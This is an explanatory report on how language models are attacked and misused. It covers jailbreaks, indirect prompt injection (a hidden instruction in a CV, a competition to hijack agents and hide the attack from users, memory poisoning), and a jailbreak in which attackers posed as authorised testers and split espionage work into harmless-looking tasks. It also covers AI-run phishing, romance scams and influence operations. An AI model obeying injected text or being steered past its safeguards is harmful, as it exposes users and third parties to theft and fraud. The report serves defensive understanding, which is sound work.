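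Its defences are to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and ban them together, to block requests that a classifier recognises as extraction, to show only a summary of the reasoning, and to require proof of identity. These make copying harder, but they can't make the answers useless to a copier, because honest customers pay for the same answers. Stronger safeguards can also push copiers to other models. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, another of the seven, stopped trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable and switched to an older Claude model and a model from an American competitor.

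Training data can leak through a model's responses. Models memorise some passages word for word, especially those repeated many times in the data, and the right query can make a model reproduce them. If a passage contains a private phone number, someone can breach its confidentiality without accessing the database it came from. Developers therefore remove duplicates and personal details before training, and some filter outputs that match known text.

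### Jailbreaks

Refusal is a learned tendency, so its strength varies with the input. Someone attempting a jailbreak looks for a wording, framing or format that makes the request unlike those the model learned to refuse. A successful jailbreak compromises the model's integrity, but any serious harm usually occurs elsewhere, when the user acts on the answer.

Developers respond by training their models on known jailbreaks and by adding classifiers, which are separate models that filter the input and output. Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. A classifier strict enough to block nearly every question about poisons will also block a nurse who needs to know which dose of a medicine is dangerous.

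Recent models resist jailbreaks better, but not in every respect. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long tasks. Anthropic found in tests that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though it rarely refused harmless ones. The results improved when safety instructions were added to the model's input on the claude.ai website, so a model's score depends partly on the system around it.

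### Why prompt injection isn't like SQL injection

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak and in direct prompt injection, for example when someone types an instruction for the model to follow into a service that should only translate it. In indirect prompt injection, as with the brochure, the user is usually a victim. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview.

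Programmers often compare this with SQL injection, a type of attack nearly 30 years old. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a library's website builds each command by pasting a visitor's search term into a line of SQL, a visitor who types SQL instead of an author's name may be able to end the library's command early and add another. A parameterised query prevents this. The website sends the database a command with an empty slot, and the database's parser works out the command's structure before the search term goes in, so whatever the visitor types can only be a search term.

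A language model has no corresponding step. The surrounding software joins the operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens, and the model calculates the next token from all of them. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the operator's part priority. But the markers work only through what the model has learned about them, so their effect is also probabilistic.

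It would be hard to build a parser that separates instructions from information, because instructions in English have no distinctive form. "Please send the signed contract to Anna by Friday" is an instruction if the user types it, but information if it appears in an email the user wants summarised. If the user has asked the assistant to deal with the email, the assistant probably should send the contract. The correct response depends on who has the authority to give the order, which can't be determined from the sentence alone.

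Some evidence suggests that a text's style can affect who a model thinks is speaking. Willison (2026) quotes researchers who rewrote attack texts to remove their distinctive style while keeping the meaning the same for a human reader. The attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The researchers call the underlying problem "role confusion" and expect attackers and defenders to keep countering each other indefinitely unless models learn to recognise roles properly.

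David C reaches a similar conclusion from the architecture alone. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be, and describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but he argues that with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the damage. Marking outside text as data helps make it rarer. A list of forbidden phrases helps much less, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

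### How often injections succeed

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition with $40,000 in prizes for hijacking 13 leading models in 41 invented scenarios. In one scenario, entrants had to use a marketing email to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the user's summary. In 34 of the scenarios, the model's final answer also had to meet certain conditions, including showing no sign of the attack. Hiding the attack there matters because many users read only the final answer, and the log of an agent's actions can be very long.

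The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more robust. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate, so the participants evidently hadn't run out of working attacks by the end.

These percentages are hard to translate into real risk. Unlike a stranger sending an email, the participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. But participants submitted only a quarter of their attempts for judging, and 13% of those succeeded. The 3% includes a lot of trial and error, and a real attacker can also keep trying if failed attempts go unnoticed.

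VentureBeat reports February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 that show the effect of repeated attacks. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.822ⁿ, which reaches 79% after only eight. Attacks therefore probably succeeded almost immediately on some tasks and kept failing on others, however often the testers tried.

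Newer models do much better. The Decoder reports that attackers had no success against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would only rule out success rates above about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers also look for whatever the testers missed, rather than choosing at random.

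TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when attackers typed into the chat and higher ones when the attack came through tools and outside content. Constantin's *AI agent security* (July 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in ten days, with methods that included poisoning an agent's memory. An instruction stored in memory can influence tasks that the user starts long after the original text is gone.

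Adding more attacks to the training data doesn't reliably help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) describes a case in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. Red teams, testers who attack a system on its owner's behalf, may collect thousands of examples that all repeat one attack. Iyer and colleagues found a similar problem in benchmarks.

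Criminals use prompt injection as well. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group, GTG-50020, that sent malicious instructions to an AI vendor's automated system for evaluating models. This exposed the system's credentials, including keys the vendor used to pay for several companies' models. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with similar methods. The group sought access to an unreleased Claude model but did not get it.

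### Excessive agency

The injection against that vendor was so damaging because the evaluation system held keys to the vendor's live services, a weakness OWASP calls excessive agency. If the system had held only a test key with a small spending limit, the same text would have gained the attackers very little.

It can cause any of the three losses. A hijacked assistant that can read files may leak them, one that can edit records may falsify them, and one that can delete a database may halt a company's operations. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. He recommends controls outside the model that don't depend on its judgement, and repeats a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

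Under this rule, the water company's assistant could not search the shared files while reading a stranger's brochure, because the company wouldn't let the stranger search them. The attack would fail even if the model followed every instruction in the hidden text. But the rule makes the assistant less useful. To answer a supplier's question from the company's files, it has to read an outside email and private documents in the same task, so a person would have to approve the reply before it goes out.

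Defenders can also use logs to catch injection attacks. An attacker usually needs several tries to get an injection right, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early sign. David C adds that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

### Using up the computing budget

Operators pay for the tokens that a model reads and writes, while a request may cost the sender almost nothing. Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 entry on Unbounded Consumption now focuses on this difference in cost and on attacks that drive up token use in reasoning models, which can produce long reasoning in response to a short question. The earlier attack that multiplies a model's output by 46 would turn a 500-token answer into 23,000 tokens. Over 10,000 requests, the operator would pay for 230 million output tokens instead of 5 million.

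The standard defence is to cap the length of answers, the number of requests and total spending. But a low cap on length cuts off honest users with long tasks, and a hard cap on spending lets an attacker shut down the service by using up the budget.

Thieves can also use a stolen key for their own work. Anthropic found that criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner pays for the computing and looks like the culprit, because the activity appears under the owner's name.

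### The model as the attacker's tool

Attackers can also use a model to attack computers that run no language model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign by GTG-1002, a group that it considers Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run programs, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

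The human operators chose the targets. Copies of Claude then mapped the networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen passwords, sorted the data by intelligence value and documented the results. The operators decided whether to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to get further into a network, and which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

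Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. That share is little evidence of who was in control, since the operators could stop at each of those decisions. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

The campaign's operators first jailbroke Claude by pretending to be carrying out authorised security tests and dividing the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. They then used it to break into the victims' systems. In the grid of obstacles and roles, Claude was the target of the first technical attack and the tool for the second. A record that mentions only the break-ins would omit the jailbreak, which is the part an AI company can do something about.

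The attackers in GTG-20006, a case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, automated more of their routine work. Anthropic links them to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard and identified more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They used AI-driven workflows to research targets, set up servers, send phishing emails, run commands on victims' machines and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

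The most unusual part was the maintenance of its malware. Security products recognise known malware by its features, so attackers traditionally had to rebuild their tools by hand once defenders had identified them. Here, AI agents monitored whether security products detected the malware, and other agents changed and rebuilt any detected malware until it went undetected. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back to defenders, at least in theory, because the attacker can adapt faster than defenders can update their products.

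People intervened mainly to revise the instructions that drove these workflows. Anthropic says that humans still set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole across its cyber cases. At least in these two cases, people seem to have moved from approving each step, as they did in 2025, to maintaining a system that runs the operations.

False findings also seem to be a smaller obstacle than in 2025, because some groups have automated the checking. GTG-50020's workflow retested reported access before adding it to the results. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, told its agents to require evidence and tried its exploits on laboratory copies of the products. Anthropic reports that one of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maker) in one month.

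Refusal training and classifiers are weak against an operator who splits a campaign into harmless-looking pieces, because each request may be one that an honest security tester would make. In the GTG-1002 case, the group's sustained activity eventually exposed it, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Stolen keys make such detection harder. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only other people's keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own.

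## Social engineering with language models

The fake supplier's email that cost the water company £38,000 was business email compromise. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) cites FBI data in which this kind of fraud has the highest median losses. A language model mainly reduces the work an attacker must do for each victim, which makes more people worth targeting.

### The four stages of an attack

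*Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides social engineering into investigation, planning, contact and execution, and argues that language models can help with all four. In the scams that researchers have studied most closely, people still handle the last step of getting the money.

Investigation means finding out enough about a target to make a message believable. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, built a tool that searches the web for a person, usually reads two to five pages, and writes a profile. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of targets, while 4% described the wrong person. The same research took the team 23 minutes per target by hand. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, searched for information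 about 7,741 employees of a German university using only their email addresses. They found public information for 4,010 of them, so they could not personalise emails to nearly half the staff. A person still has to choose whom to attack and provide any information that isn't public, such as the supplier's letters in the water company's files.

Planning means choosing a pretext, the false story that gives the target a reason to comply. A model can suggest pretexts, draft the dialogue and propose a follow-up if the target hesitates. But in Heiding and colleagues' system, people did much of the planning in advance by writing more than 2,000 characters of instructions based on established principles of persuasion, such as authority and scarcity. Czybik and colleagues likewise invented a set of senders and had the model pick one for each employee. This work takes skill, but it only has to be done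 once per campaign.

Contact with victims is the easiest stage of a social engineering attack to automate, because models write fluently in many languages and can hold many conversations at once. Scammers still tend to use a person when a victim asks for a live video call. The attacker also needs a way to reach people, such as web domains, advertisements or social media accounts, and software can set up some of these.

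In the execution stage, the attacker obtains the login, payment or information and uses it. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from compounds in Southeast Asia that run romance-baiting scams, in which a scammer builds a romantic or friendly relationship with the victim over weeks, then steers them into a fake investment. Most were low-level workers, predominantly survivors of trafficking. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% made first contact or kept up the conversations, largely from scripts. Once a victim trusted them, they had to hand over to senior staff, who pressed for larger and larger payments. Insiders considered this stage too important to automate, because a mistake could waste weeks of work.

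*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) found that models can themselves be persuaded to break their rules. This blurs the category of social engineering, because the attacker uses a social method to get past a machine's rule.

### How often people click

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. A lightly edited spam email got clicks from 12% of its group. An email by human experts got 54%, as did emails that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and an automated tool sent without human help. In the fourth group, where people checked the AI's emails and corrected some, the rate was 56%. The team first released these figures in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (December 2024). In an earlier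 experiment led by Heiding, emails by people using psychological techniques had a click rate of 79%, against 44% for emails by GPT-4.

The equal scores don't prove that the model had caught up with the experts. Each group had only about 25 people, so the AI's true click rate could be from roughly 35% to 71%. A formatting error also changed how the link looked in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of their recipients clicked. Without those emails, the experts' click rate would have been 5 out of 13, or 38%.

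The university study by Czybik and colleagues is much larger, and the model did worse in it. About 10% of the staff who received a personalised AI email clicked, compared with 3.7% for generic AI emails and 4.1% for generic emails written by a person. A senior researcher wrote personalised emails to another 100 people, spending seven minutes on each, and 24.2% of those who received one clicked.

Several differences between the studies could explain why the person's emails did better than the model's here. Czybik and colleagues used small models on their own hardware, as a secretive attacker might, instead of a leading commercial model. Their human author also researched each target, whereas Heiding and colleagues' experts sent everyone in their group the same email. The university had also warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the rates.

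The near-tripling from generic to personalised AI emails also overstates the effect of personalisation. Most generic emails went to staff with no public profile, who may behave differently. Among staff with profiles, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on generic emails, depending on the email and on how much information was public. Personalisation therefore appears to have less than doubled the click rate for an AI email, though these comparison groups were small, at about 100 people each.

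More information about a target also did not make the emails work better. Click rates were 12.7% for staff with little public information, 12.1% for those with a moderate amount, and only about half that for those with the most. When given a long profile, the model tended to paraphrase and drift off topic, so the emails contained fewer recognisable details. People with more public information may also be more careful, although their response to generic emails was not clearly different from that of other staff.

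To study which details matter in phishing, Francia and colleagues had GPT-4o write emails to 180 American workers using four levels of personal information, from the workplace alone up to a colleague's name and a shared project. The workers knew the emails were fake and said what they would do with each. The odds of saying they would click rose by 28% per level, roughly doubling from the lowest to the highest. Details that fitted the person's job made an email more credible, while wrong or vague ones raised suspicion. Among workers who wouldn't click, more personal emails led to fewer reports and more deletions, which is bad for employers that rely on reports to warn other staff.

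*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found a similar pattern in 35 AI-generated emails based on public social media posts. Emails that readers considered more personal also seemed less suspicious to them, with a rank correlation of −0.49. Such ratings help explain why people trust an email, but they don't measure how often people would click on it in practice.

Heiding and Lermen, working with Reuters journalists, sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California, and 12 people clicked. That is 11% of the volunteers but only 4.5% of the emails, so a campaign's success rate depends on whether researchers count people or emails. The study had no control group, so it doesn't show whether AI made the emails more effective or whether older people are easier to deceive.

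Heiding and Lermen call the 12 people "compromised", but they had only opened a link. A click shows that the pretext worked well enough to get someone to the next step, but not that they would have typed a password or sent money, and some people may click out of curiosity. A click can still do damage on its own if the page attacks the visitor's browser, which is one reason companies count clicks.

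### What a scam costs and earns

A simple model of a scammer's profit is

profit = *N*(*pv* − *c*) − *F*

where *N* is the number of targets, *p* is the share of them who end up losing money, *v* is the average amount taken from each victim, *c* is the cost per target, and *F* is the fixed cost, such as building the software.

Suppose a scam succeeds with 0.1% of targets and takes $1,000 from each victim, so the average target brings in $1. If researching and writing to each target costs $5, the scammer loses $4 per target, and approaching more people only increases the loss. If a model cuts the cost to $0.05, the scammer gains $0.95 per target before fixed costs. The scam now pays even though the message is no more persuasive than before. The scammer can also afford to target poorer people. At the same success rate, making a profit previously required taking more than $5,000 from each victim,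 but now requires just over $50.

Heiding and colleagues' measurements suggest that costs do fall this sharply, though the saving depends on wages. Their manual process took about 34 minutes per target, which would cost $19.58 at the average US wage but only $1.28 at the global average they use. The AI cost about four cents per email, plus one cent for web domains. Czybik and colleagues reported a cost of less than three cents.

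The success rate is much harder to estimate. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figures for how often a click leads to money, so they borrowed rates from online marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale. They also assumed that a scammer gains $136 per victim and spends $16,120 to build the tool. The table shows how many people a scammer would have to email to break even. The middle column gives their results, and the last column repeats their calculation with the 10% click rate from the German university.

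| Share of clicks that lead to money | Targets needed if 54% click | Targets needed if 10% click |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 2,832 | about 16,300 |
| 2.35% | 9,878 | about 69,500 |
| 0.6% | 45,860 | never breaks even |

In the last case, the average email earns 8.2 cents but costs 8.75 cents, including a minute of a person's time. So automated phishing may be very profitable or unprofitable, depending on a conversion rate that nobody has measured for criminals. The estimates also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

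The amount taken per victim is also uncertain. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures for 2024, when more than 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud. That averages about $33,000 each, more than 200 times the $136 in the phishing model. People who lose a lot are probably more likely to report it, and a few huge losses raise the average, but long scams can still take far more from one person than a single email usually does.

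### Scams that last for weeks

Scam compounds gave language models to their workers instead of automating the conversations. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model, even though automating a long scam should save more than automating an email, because the main expense is the weeks of labour each target takes. All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish messages and draft replies from the chat history.

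Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could carry out social engineering alone. They had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp for a week with a person and an AI agent, both strangers whom the volunteers believed to be human. The agent sent short messages with typing delays and occasional mistakes. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteers to install a harmless app. Ten people (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. On average, the volunteers also trusted the AI more.

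The AI had some advantages in this test. It recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle game, so the apps may account for part of the difference. The human partners had six hours of training, far less experience than a working scammer. Ten of the 32 people who started dropped out. Still, the volunteers sent the AI 70 to 80% of their messages, and one described it as a very good listener. A worker handling dozens of conversations can't be as patient in each one as a model can.

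### Scams that companies and police have found

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, probably in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating agency for men in Indonesia. Advertisements aimed at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The conversation then moved to Telegram, where the men received both automated replies and messages from staff using ChatGPT. A "mentor" pressed each man to pay for increasingly expensive "tasks", and the staff estimated how much they could take from him at the end. Their own messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

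A second network posed as lawyers who could recover money for scam victims, then charged the victims fees in advance. It used ChatGPT mostly for translation, but also for fake bar association membership cards. OpenAI concludes that how a scam reaches its targets plays a significant part in its success, however much AI it uses. For example, targeted advertisements seem to have been a key reason for the dating scam's success.

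Anthropic found a more automated operation, GTG-15001, in which a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 per person. Users had to buy coins to keep matching and messaging, so the studio could profit from the conversations without a specialist to arrange a large final payment. This may be why it could automate much more than the compounds. It still paid real people to make video calls and follow users on social media, and the apps had roughly one real profile for every three AI personas.

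Both reports show that criminals use models at scale, but neither can show how much extra money the models brought in. The FBI's $4.9 billion total doesn't show this either, because it covers online fraud against older Americans with or without AI. Heiding and Lermen also cite US Federal Trade Commission data showing that reports of high-loss impersonation scams in this age group more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024, but much of that period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Asking victims whether AI was involved would undercount its use, because victims who never suspected a chatbot wouldn't report one.

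### Protecting the login and the payment

A defender could try to recognise the scam from its text. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified about 97% of phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones, a sample so small that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. The German university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 phishing emails. Three common content filters detected none of the romance-baiting conversations that Gressel and colleagues gave them, because friendly messages look harmless. Claude's instructions in the dating-app case also read like those for an ordinary companion service, and neither the deception nor the charges were visible within a conversation.

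But the attacker eventually needs a login, a payment or a piece of information, and a defender can protect these without judging the text. If the water company had required staff to ring a supplier on a number already on file before changing its bank details, the fraud would probably have failed, however well written the model's messages were.

Phishing-resistant authentication, such as a passkey or a hardware security key, is the strongest common protection for logins. Either one works only with the web address where the user registered it, so it won't sign in to a copy of the site, even if the copy fools the user. A code sent by text message is weaker because the victim can type it into the fake site, and the attacker can then use it on the real one. Passkeys and security keys don't stop every attack. For example, the GTG-20006 espionage group's main technique was to abuse the genuine sign-in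 process for cloud email, where the web address is correct.

Czybik and colleagues recommend requiring more than a password for all critical services and limiting what each account can reach, though they didn't measure how much harm this prevents. BIFOLD, a Berlin institute where two of them work, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually get attackers into some accounts. Training is a less certain defence. Two similar exercises at the university in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, compared with 4.1% for the generic human-written email in the new study. Staff may have learned to recognise that kind of email, but holidays and unused accounts could also explain the drop, and the personalised emails still had higher click rates.

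Call-backs protect payments and confidential information, provided the employee chooses the number to call. Du and colleagues cite a case in which fraudsters used phishing and a fake video call to get an employee to authorise a $25 million transfer. The employee had apparently seen a familiar face, but the attackers controlled the call. Call-backs are harder to apply to private victims, who may not want anyone else's opinion. The fake lawyers in OpenAI's report sent their victims confidentiality agreements to discourage them from seeking help.

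A bank can also delay or refuse a suspicious payment. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's study had recently avoided losing money in a real scam because the bank declined the transaction. A single case can't show how often banks succeed, and delays also hold up honest customers. Delays help less against a scam that lasts for weeks, since the victim may still believe in it when the delay ends. The fake lawyers avoided banks' checks on transfers to them by asking for cryptocurrency.

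Blocking even some automated phishing can matter because its profit margins may be thin. Suppose 10% of targets click and the attacker makes money from 2.35% of those clicks. If better checks stopped half of these losses, the attacker would need about 223,000 targets to break even, up from about 69,500. A romance scam that takes tens of thousands of dollars from each victim could stay profitable much more easily after the same reduction.

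## Influence operations that use language models

In the water company's case, the attacker produced thirty articles and a fake local newspaper that nobody had heard of. An influence operation has to get this material to an audience while hiding who is behind it. So far, language models have made such material much cheaper to write but have helped less with finding readers.

### From the client to the final report

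An operation starts with a client, such as a government, a party or a company. Some clients hire a firm, which lets them deny involvement. Anthropic found advertising or marketing firms behind two of the nine operations in its September 2026 report. Models play little direct part at this stage, but they may lower a firm's costs enough for smaller clients to afford its services.

In the planning stage, operators choose an audience, a message and a timetable. Three accounts linked to Iranian state propaganda bodies, which Anthropic tracks together as GTG-34001, used Claude to write operating manuals, target lists and campaign plans. GTG-84005, which Anthropic traced to a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build a system that combined census and voter data. The system aimed messages about race, religion and royalty at voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies.

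Operators then create personas who appear to hold the client's views. A model can write their biographies, and an image generator can supply their faces. Some operators impersonate a real person instead. GTG-84006, linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by an activist and imitate him in live conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they weren't talking to him.

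Influence operations use language models to draft, translate and rewrite content. In GTG-54006, one person in Bangladesh ran a program that asked Claude for batches of 15 headlines, 3 invented news stories and 15 descriptions of pictures to go with them. The operation produced at least 300 false stories. Operators can also use models to hide where a claim came from. Some had Claude remove the names of state news agencies from republished articles, and one told it to leave out its warnings that claims were unverified.

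Distribution puts the content where people might see it, such as on a website, a video channel or a newspaper's opinion page. The Bangladeshi operator used a script that scheduled YouTube videos weeks ahead. A model can write such a script but can't ensure that anyone watches the videos.

Amplification makes content look popular, so social networks show it to more people and readers assume the opinion is common. The Malaysian platform managed about a thousand fake accounts on X, each of which behaved like an ordinary user for a while before it was used for amplification. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account.

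Finally, the operators report to their client or superiors. They have a reason to exaggerate, since their pay may depend on results, and a model can easily write an impressive report about a failed operation. Operators also use models to manage staff. At a radio station in the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking coordinator (GTG-04001) had Claude score employees' articles, partly on their politics, and recommend whom to dismiss.

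### The Breakout Scale

Investigators often rate an operation's results on the Breakout Scale, whose six categories describe how far content has spread beyond the operation's own accounts. Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI as an investigator, published the scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020.

| Category | How far the content has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Batches of tweets praising a Kenyan minister |
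| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms but only one community on each | GTG-54002's fake news sites |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | GTG-54006's invented news for rural Bangladesh |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat it uncritically | GTG-04001's radio stories in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Prominent people, such as politicians or celebrities, amplify it | "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America |
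| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | None of the cases in this section |

Most ratings are low. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the five operations OpenAI disrupted rated above Category Two. Anthropic rated eight of its nine cases in 2026, placing one in Category One, three in Two, three in Three and one in Four.

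Some operations are hard to place in a single category. Anthropic put GTG-54006 in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but it found no evidence that they reached a wider audience, which sounds more like Category Two by Nimmo's definitions. The radio station is also an awkward fit for Category Four. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded it, so its broadcasts were the operation's own output. Strictly speaking, only the stories that other local outlets carried had broken out.

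Audience figures can mislead as well. OpenAI investigated a supposed news outlet, Focus Lens News, whose X account had 17,000 followers. Someone had created the account in 2014 under another name, posted for three days and then left it inactive for nearly ten years. This pattern is typical of a hijacked account, and its followers had probably never chosen to follow a news outlet.

A more basic weakness is that the scale measures reach rather than belief. A false story that a senator repeats on television is in Category Five even if no viewer believes it, while a story that stays in one Facebook group is in Category One even if all the members believe it and change their votes. Investigators can see who repeated a story, but they need surveys or experiments to find out whether it changed anyone's mind. A rating also doesn't show how much a language model contributed.

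### Seventy news sites with few readers

Anthropic traced GTG-54002 to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The agency registered domains for about 70 news websites within ten weeks in mid-2025 and paired each site with an account on X. More than 250 other X accounts, many with AI-generated faces, commented on the sites' stories and spread them.

The agency used Claude to write the text. Each request specified a format, an exact length and three or four links to other pages, so that the agency could publish the output automatically. Some articles were original. Others were real journalists' reports that Claude rewrote with a political slant, sometimes giving the same report opposite slants for different audiences or adding politics to a story that had none. The agency published the results under the names of invented reporters.

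The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or around 127 per site. At an hour per article, one person would have needed about five working years to write them. But most of the content Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real people, and the company rated the operation Category Two.

It isn't clear who paid for the sites. They had no consistent ideology, and Anthropic thinks they supported whoever was paying at the time. Anthropic found signs of one or more clients with a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, including 318 articles about Congo that were mostly favorable to its government. Those articles were less than 4% of the total. The rest may have been for other clients, or may have been meant to make the sites look like real newspapers and rank higher in search results.

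The network wasn't very careful. On 11 September 2025, its supposedly independent newsrooms published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of each other.

### Newsrooms that already had an audience

GTG-24015 is Anthropic's name for four accounts whose users produced material for Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into articles in Russian. A contractor turned Telegram posts into Spanish articles for Latin America. An employee of a state-owned outlet used Claude to write headlines, screen captions and voice-over scripts based on material from Russian newswires, the foreign intelligence service and the defence ministry. At least one of these items went on air.

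In each case, Claude worked as a sub-editor in an existing newsroom, preparing other people's copy for publication. This let one employee produce far more, but the broadcaster already had its audience.

Material that Russian state media publish under their own names is propaganda, but not necessarily an influence operation, because the audience can see who published it. In this case, the former editor's material passed through a chain of Russian and Moldovan outlets, which concealed its origin and made one claim seem to have several independent sources. The former editor also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025. The contractor also supplied a Telegram channel that posed as independent local commentary.

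Items from established outlets don't always reach a large audience. Where Anthropic could match Claude's output to published material, the material ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to the broadcast. Anthropic couldn't determine how much of the outlets' total output came from Claude. This is the only case Anthropic didn't rate on the Breakout Scale, which is poorly suited to an operation whose own channels include an international television network.

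### Invented journalists in real publications

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed an Iranian operation it called "Bogus Bylines". The operators invented seven freelance writers and placed almost 100 articles under their names. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how they got the articles into more than a dozen real outlets. The earliest appeared in July 2025, and the pace of publication increased in March 2026, after war broke out between Iran, Israel and the United States.

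The operators gave ChatGPT an English draft and asked how well it met a particular publication's guidelines. They then approved its revisions and had it write a covering email to the editor. An editor who looked up the supposed author, "Michael Harrison", would have found a professional biography written by ChatGPT and profiles on several social networks. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that the operators offered the articles to small and medium-sized outlets, which may have less time to check contributors.

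A column by "Ervin B. Hoskins" on the consequences of the war reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. It came through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. The publisher, David Adlerstein, thought the column suited his readers and trusted PeaceVoice, so he didn't check who Hoskins was, and PeaceVoice didn't know. Publishing was easier at other outlets, such as the American political site Daily Kos, where the articles appeared in a section that lets users publish without the advance editing that staff writers receive.

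The articles weren't necessarily false. Mina points out that an article could make a legitimate criticism of American or Israeli policy while hiding who had commissioned it.

i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026) reports that, besides placing newspaper articles, the operators had ChatGPT write social media comments. The comments cast the United States as the aggressor and Iran as a victim standing up to it, and warned that Israel was an unreliable ally.

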